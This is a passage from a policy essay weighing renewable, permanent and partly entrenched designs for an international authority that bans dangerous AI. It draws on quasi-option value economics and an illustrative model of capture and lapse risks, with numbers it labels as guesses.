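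National courts could provide a more independent check if each reserved the right to reject the authority's reading of the core, as Germany's judges have done with the EU. This would make it much harder for the authority to expand its powers unnoticed. But it would also let a great power's courts excuse their own government from the ban on dangerous AI that the authority exists to enforce.

Narrow wording gives honest judges less room to reinterpret a rule, though dishonest judges can get around even the narrowest wording. "No official may serve for more than eight years" is far less open to interpretation than Norway's clause, which since 1814 has forbidden amendments that contradict the "spirit" of the constitution. The founders could keep the core short and put technical limits in a schedule that members can revise every few months, but whoever revised the schedule would decide what the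 ban meant in practice.

Member states could also have the right to overrule the court. In Canada, legislatures can override court rulings on certain rights for five years at a time, and must vote again to renew the override. If nine-tenths of an AI authority's members could do the same, they could correct a court that had misread the core or fallen under somebody's control. But they could also suspend the ban on dangerous AI for five years, which might be long enough for a developer to build it.

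## Comparing permanent, renewable and partly entrenched authorities

A renewable authority can lapse while the world still needs it. Making the authority permanent removes that risk, but outsiders then cannot correct it once the wrong people control it. Choosing among a renewable authority, a permanent one and one with a fixed core of rules means weighing the risk of losing a needed authority against the risk of being stuck with a bad one.

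### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists have studied a similar problem, the choice of whether to build on wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that delaying a step that cannot be undone has a benefit when people expect to learn more. Claude Henry made the same point independently that year. This benefit is called quasi-option value.

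OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest that a government could clear for farming. Clearing it is irreversible, and nobody yet knows how valuable the forest is. If the government keeps the forest for now and clears it later, the total benefit is 140. If the government never clears it, the total benefit is 320 should the forest prove valuable and 60 otherwise.

Suppose the two possibilities are equally likely, and clearing the forest today would be worth 200. A promise to keep it forever would be worth 190 on average, so a government that had to make a permanent decision now would clear it. But waiting is worth 230 on average, because the government would keep a valuable forest (320) and clear a poor one (140). The quasi-option value is 30, the difference between waiting and the better of the two immediate commitments.

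Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that option value is never negative, since people who learn something new can still do what they would have done anyway. It does not depend on people disliking risk, but it is zero if waiting brings no new information.

Starting with a renewable AI authority keeps options open, as leaving a forest standing does. Its members could make it permanent later, but outsiders could never make a permanent authority renewable. On this reasoning, states should start with a renewable authority.

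### Irreversible losses on both sides

A renewable authority might lapse, and humanity might die out before anyone restored it. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) supports paying to keep options open, but warns that sometimes every option risks irreversible harm and that regulation itself may cause such harm.

Climate policy has the same difficulty. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, explains that greenhouse gases stay in the air for a very long time, which is a reason to cut emissions early. But money spent on cleaner power stations cannot be recovered, which is a reason to wait. He concludes that the net effect depends on the details of each model.

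In Pindyck's models, uncertainty is a reason to delay adopting an emissions policy, because adoption commits people to lower emissions in all future years, while a short delay adds only that period's emissions. A permanent authority is a similar commitment because it binds every later century, while delaying the decision by ten years gives up only ten years of whatever extra safety permanence provides.

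The possibility of catastrophe can reverse this conclusion, though not always. Pindyck describes a model by Harry Clarke and William Reed in which pollution may trigger a disaster that permanently reduces everyone's welfare to zero. People should pollute less if the chance of disaster rises steeply with pollution, but more if the chance is the same however much they pollute, because holding back would not protect them. The equivalent question for an AI authority is how much it would reduce the hazard rate. Quasi-option value cannot settle that, so the comparison needs numerical estimates.

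### An illustrative model

The following model is only an illustration, and most of its numbers are invented. It adds lapse and capture to the earlier survival formula:

- The chance of an existential catastrophe is 10 per cent a century without an authority and 1 per cent with one.
- In each century, there is a probability *q* that somebody captures the authority. If nobody corrects this, the result is a permanent dystopia, which counts as a failure just as extinction does.
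- States correct 80 per cent of captures of a renewable authority and none of a permanent one.
- A renewable authority is out of action in 10 per cent of centuries, and states restore it by the start of the next.

When *q* is 5 per cent, a permanent authority gets through a century successfully with probability 0.99 × 0.95, or 0.9405. The probability that it gets through ten centuries is 0.9405¹⁰, or about 54 per cent.

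For a renewable authority, the average risk of catastrophe is 1.9 per cent a century (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%). One capture in five goes uncorrected, which adds a 1 per cent risk of dystopia a century. The chance of success over ten centuries is therefore (0.981 × 0.99)¹⁰, or about 75 per cent.

| Chance of capture per century | Permanent | Renewable | No authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 86% | 82% | 35% |
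| 1.1% | 81% | 81% | 35% |
| 5% | 54% | 75% | 35% |
| 10% | 32% | 67% | 35% |

The permanent authority does slightly better than the renewable one if capture is very unlikely, but the renewable one does much better if capture is more likely. If the chance of capture is above about 9 per cent a century, humanity would be better off with no authority than with a permanent one.

### The break-even rule

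To see where the balance tips, let *h* be the hazard rate with an authority, *L* the chance of a lapse, *D* the hazard that a lapse adds, and *k* the chance that states correct a capture. When all the risks are small, the chance of failure each century is roughly:

- Permanent: *h* + *q*
- Renewable: *h* + *LD* + *q*(1 − *k*)

The permanent authority is safer when its total is lower. Cancelling the terms that appear in both leaves a simple rule:

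*LD* > *qk*

Permanence is better if the chance of a lapse multiplied by the hazard it adds is greater than the chance of capture multiplied by the chance of correcting it. Here a lapse happens in 10 per cent of centuries and adds 9 percentage points of risk, so the first product is 0.9 per cent. The second is 0.8*q*, so permanence is better if *q* is below about 1.1 per cent.

The rule also shows why the kind of danger matters. With the copyable weapon described earlier, a five-year lapse led to catastrophe about two-thirds of the time. If the authority still has a 10 per cent chance of lapsing each century, permanence is better as long as the chance of capture is below roughly 8 per cent. If the hazard without an authority is only 2 per cent a century, that threshold falls to about 0.13 per cent.

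Strictly, *k* should be the extra chance of correction that outsiders provide, because people inside a permanent authority might sometimes overthrow its captors. If they succeeded a fifth of the time, removability would add 60 percentage points to the chance of correction rather than 80, and the break-even would rise to 1.5 per cent.

### What founders could learn by waiting

Suppose the founders think the authority's chance of capture is equally likely to be 0.5 or 5 per cent a century. A permanent authority would then have an average 70 per cent chance of success over ten centuries, and a renewable one 78 per cent. If the founders' successors learned the true figure after one century, they could choose to make the authority permanent only if capture was unlikely. That would raise the chance of success to 80 per cent, so the quasi-option value, the gain from being able to decide later, is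 about 2 percentage points.

However, they would need a good way to learn how likely capture is, because a century without a capture should raise their confidence that the risk is low only from 50 to 51 per cent. They would learn far more by investigating failed attempts at capture.

Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive regardless of what people decided about the land. But much of the evidence about an AI authority would arrive only if states created one and watched it closely.

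A small option value would not be surprising. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. A survey about water quality at an Iowa lake found that people placed a high value on being able to learn before deciding, but it had only 158 respondents.

### Is a permanent dystopia as bad as extinction?

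The model treats extinction and a perpetual dystopia as equally bad, which is a moral judgement. Both would deprive humanity of a good future. 80,000 Hours says that a truly perpetual dystopia could be "as bad as (or possibly even worse than)" extinction. It could be worse if it contained a great deal of suffering, since there would be none after extinction. Digital minds could make this more likely if they can suffer, because a regime might be able to control them even more completely than people. It could, for example, reset a simulation to a moment before the regime's leaders lost control.

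On the other hand, most people who lived under Stalin or Mao presumably still thought their lives were worth living, and a permanent tyranny might contain billions of such lives. A tyranny that seemed permanent might also end, as 80,000 Hours expects most long-lasting totalitarian regimes to do eventually. If it ended with humanity's prospects intact, it would have been what Ord calls a dark age, whereas humanity could not recover from extinction.

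People who disagree about this can multiply the right side of the rule by *b*, which is how bad an uncorrected capture is compared with extinction. If capture is half as bad, the break-even rises from 1.1 to about 2.25 per cent. If it is twice as bad, the break-even falls to about 0.6 per cent. In that case, a permanent authority with a 5 per cent chance of capture would be worse than no authority, even though it would make humanity far more likely to survive.

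AI companies might also capture the authority only to weaken its limits, which would leave people exposed to the original 10 per cent hazard but not to tyranny. If every uncorrected capture were like this and the chance of capture were 5 per cent, humanity would have a 78 per cent chance of lasting ten centuries with a permanent authority and an 80 per cent chance with a renewable one. The renewable authority's large advantage in the main table therefore depends on captures being terrible as well as common.

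### When one failure makes another more likely

The model also treats lapses, captures and catastrophes as independent, but they might have common causes. States would be most tempted to abandon a renewable authority when a race looked most attractive, which is also when a lapse would be most dangerous. If the hazard during a lapse were 30 per cent rather than 10, the break-even chance of capture would rise to 3.6 per cent.

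Permanence could make capture more likely, because an authority that nobody can remove is more valuable to whoever controls it. Suppose the chance of capture is 1.5 per cent a century for a permanent authority and 0.5 per cent for a renewable one. Capture then adds 1.5 percentage points of risk under the permanent authority, while lapses and uncorrected captures together add 1 point under the renewable one, so the renewable authority is safer. But renewal votes could also lead to capture, because a great power might demand control of the authority's board in return for its vote.

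A major war might cause a renewable authority to lapse, but the winner of the same war might seize a permanent one. Making the authority permanent would then replace the risk of lapse with the risk of seizure, without removing the threat of war.

### Whether the power to remove the authority survives capture

The assumption that states correct 80 per cent of captures is probably too optimistic, because people who capture an authority can also capture the procedure for removing them. A renewal clause may therefore fail when members need it.

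Presidents who want to stay in office beyond their legal term provide some evidence. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2019) followed 234 incumbents in 106 countries. According to the University of Virginia School of Law, two-thirds of the presidents who tried to evade their term limits succeeded, and they all used legal strategies rather than ignoring the constitution outright. The paper found that courts mostly approved these attempts, and suggests that broad resistance movements might be better at stopping them. This means that states need enough independent power to enforce a vote to close an AI authority.

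V-Dem, a research institute that measures democracy around the world, gives somewhat more hopeful figures. Between 1900 and 2023, countries reversed 46 per cent of the declines towards autocracy that began in democracies, on average within about five years of the start. In the last thirty years, 54 per cent of the democracies that broke down recovered, but many of them soon began to decline again.

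If states corrected 46 per cent of captures, the break-even chance of capture would be about 2 per cent. If they corrected only a third, the same share as presidents who failed to evade their limits, it would be 2.7 per cent. At a 5 per cent chance of capture, the renewable authority would still be better if states corrected more than about 17 per cent of captures.

National governments are an imperfect comparison. The member states of a removable authority would still have their own courts, police and armies, which protesters facing a president usually lack. But officials who controlled the world's best AI systems might be much harder to remove than any president. If a captured authority could not be corrected, the right to close it would not protect people against capture and would still expose them to lapses, so the permanent authority would be better in the model.

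### A lapse that proves final

So far, states have always restored a renewable authority after it lapsed, but they might not restore one governing AI, especially if one state had already won the AI race.

If one lapse in ten were final, the break-even would rise from 1.1 to about 1.5 per cent, and if every lapse were final, to about 3.8 per cent. In that extreme case, with a 0.5 per cent chance of capture, humanity's chance of success over ten centuries would be 64 per cent with the renewable authority and 86 per cent with the permanent one. Over a hundred centuries, the chances would be 0.02 per cent and 22 per cent.

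At a 5 per cent chance of capture, though, the renewable authority would still do better over ten centuries, at 60 per cent against 54 per cent. Losing the authority leaves humanity with a 10 per cent risk each century, whereas an uncorrected capture is an immediate failure.

If states always restored the authority after ten years instead of a century, a lapse would add only about a tenth as much risk, and the break-even would fall to roughly 0.1 per cent. Rebuilding faster therefore helps a renewable authority more than modestly reducing the number of lapses.

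### A fixed core in the model

A partly entrenched authority is meant to make lapses rarer without making captures permanent. Its entrenched rules might protect the ban on the most dangerous systems and the members' power to replace the officials who enforce it. Suppose entrenching them reduces the chance of a lapse from 10 to 2 per cent a century, but makes the authority harder to correct, so that states reverse only 60 per cent of captures.

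| Chance of capture per century | Permanent | Renewable | Partly entrenched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 86% | 82% | 87% |
| 1.1% | 81% | 81% | 85% |
| 5% | 54% | 75% | 73% |
| 10% | 32% | 67% | 59% |

With these numbers, the partly entrenched authority beats both others if the chance of capture is between about 0.3 and 3.6 per cent. It beats the permanent authority only if correcting captures prevents more harm than its remaining lapses cause. It beats the renewable one only if it prevents more harm from lapses than it adds by making captures harder to correct.

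The second condition is difficult to meet if the core is weak. If entrenchment reduced the chance of a lapse only from 10 to 9 per cent and the chance of capture were 5 per cent, it would meet the condition only if it reduced the correction rate by less than 2 percentage points. Hein found that entrenchment clauses seldom protected democracy in European courts, which is a reason to take the possibility of a weak core seriously.

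A core could also contain a ruinous mistake that members could otherwise have repaired. The partly entrenched authority has its largest lead over the better of the other two at a 1.1 per cent chance of capture, and an extra 5 per cent chance of such a mistake would eliminate that lead. The founders would therefore need to be very confident in any rule they made unamendable.

### Which numbers have evidence behind them

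| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard without an authority | 10% a century | Expert judgement, with wide disagreement |
| Hazard with an authority | 1% a century | Guess |
| Chance of a lapse | 10% a century | Guess; ordinary organisations end more often |
| Captures corrected | 80% | Guess; national governments suggest a lower figure |
| Chance of capture | 0.5% to 10% a century | Guess |
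| Effects of a fixed core | 2% lapse, 60% corrected | Guess |

The 10 per cent hazard is within the range of published estimates, which are opinions rather than measurements. Besides Ord's one in six, Thorstad cites a median estimate of 19 per cent for human extinction by 2100 from participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford. He also cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave civilisation a 50 per cent chance of collapsing by then, though people might recover from a collapse. In a post for Econlib, Caplan argues that few problems in the history of totalitarianism proved as intolerable as they seemed at the time. If that is also true of AI, both the hazard and the benefit of permanence are lower.

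Nobody knows how far an authority would reduce the risk, and Jebari and Adler call the reduction from a world system of governance "difficult to predict". If the authority reduced the risk only to 5 per cent a century, a lapse would matter less, and the break-even chance of capture would fall to about 0.7 per cent.

There is not even a close precedent for capture. Caplan's 5 per cent estimate for a lasting world tyranny allows for the chance that no world government ever forms. His 25 per cent estimate, which assumes a world with only one country, is more relevant. Spread evenly over ten centuries, it comes to about 2.8 per cent a century. That is above the main break-even of 1.1 per cent, but it is a guess about a full world government rather than an AI inspectorate.

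The chance of a lapse is the estimate with the most data behind it, and the data support permanence. Many of the international organisations that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted ended within a few decades. If a renewable AI authority were lapsed in half of all centuries, the break-even chance of capture would rise to 5.6 per cent, and the permanent authority would do slightly better even in the 5 per cent case (54 per cent against 51). But states that had just lost their protection against extinction would have good reason to restore it in less than a century.
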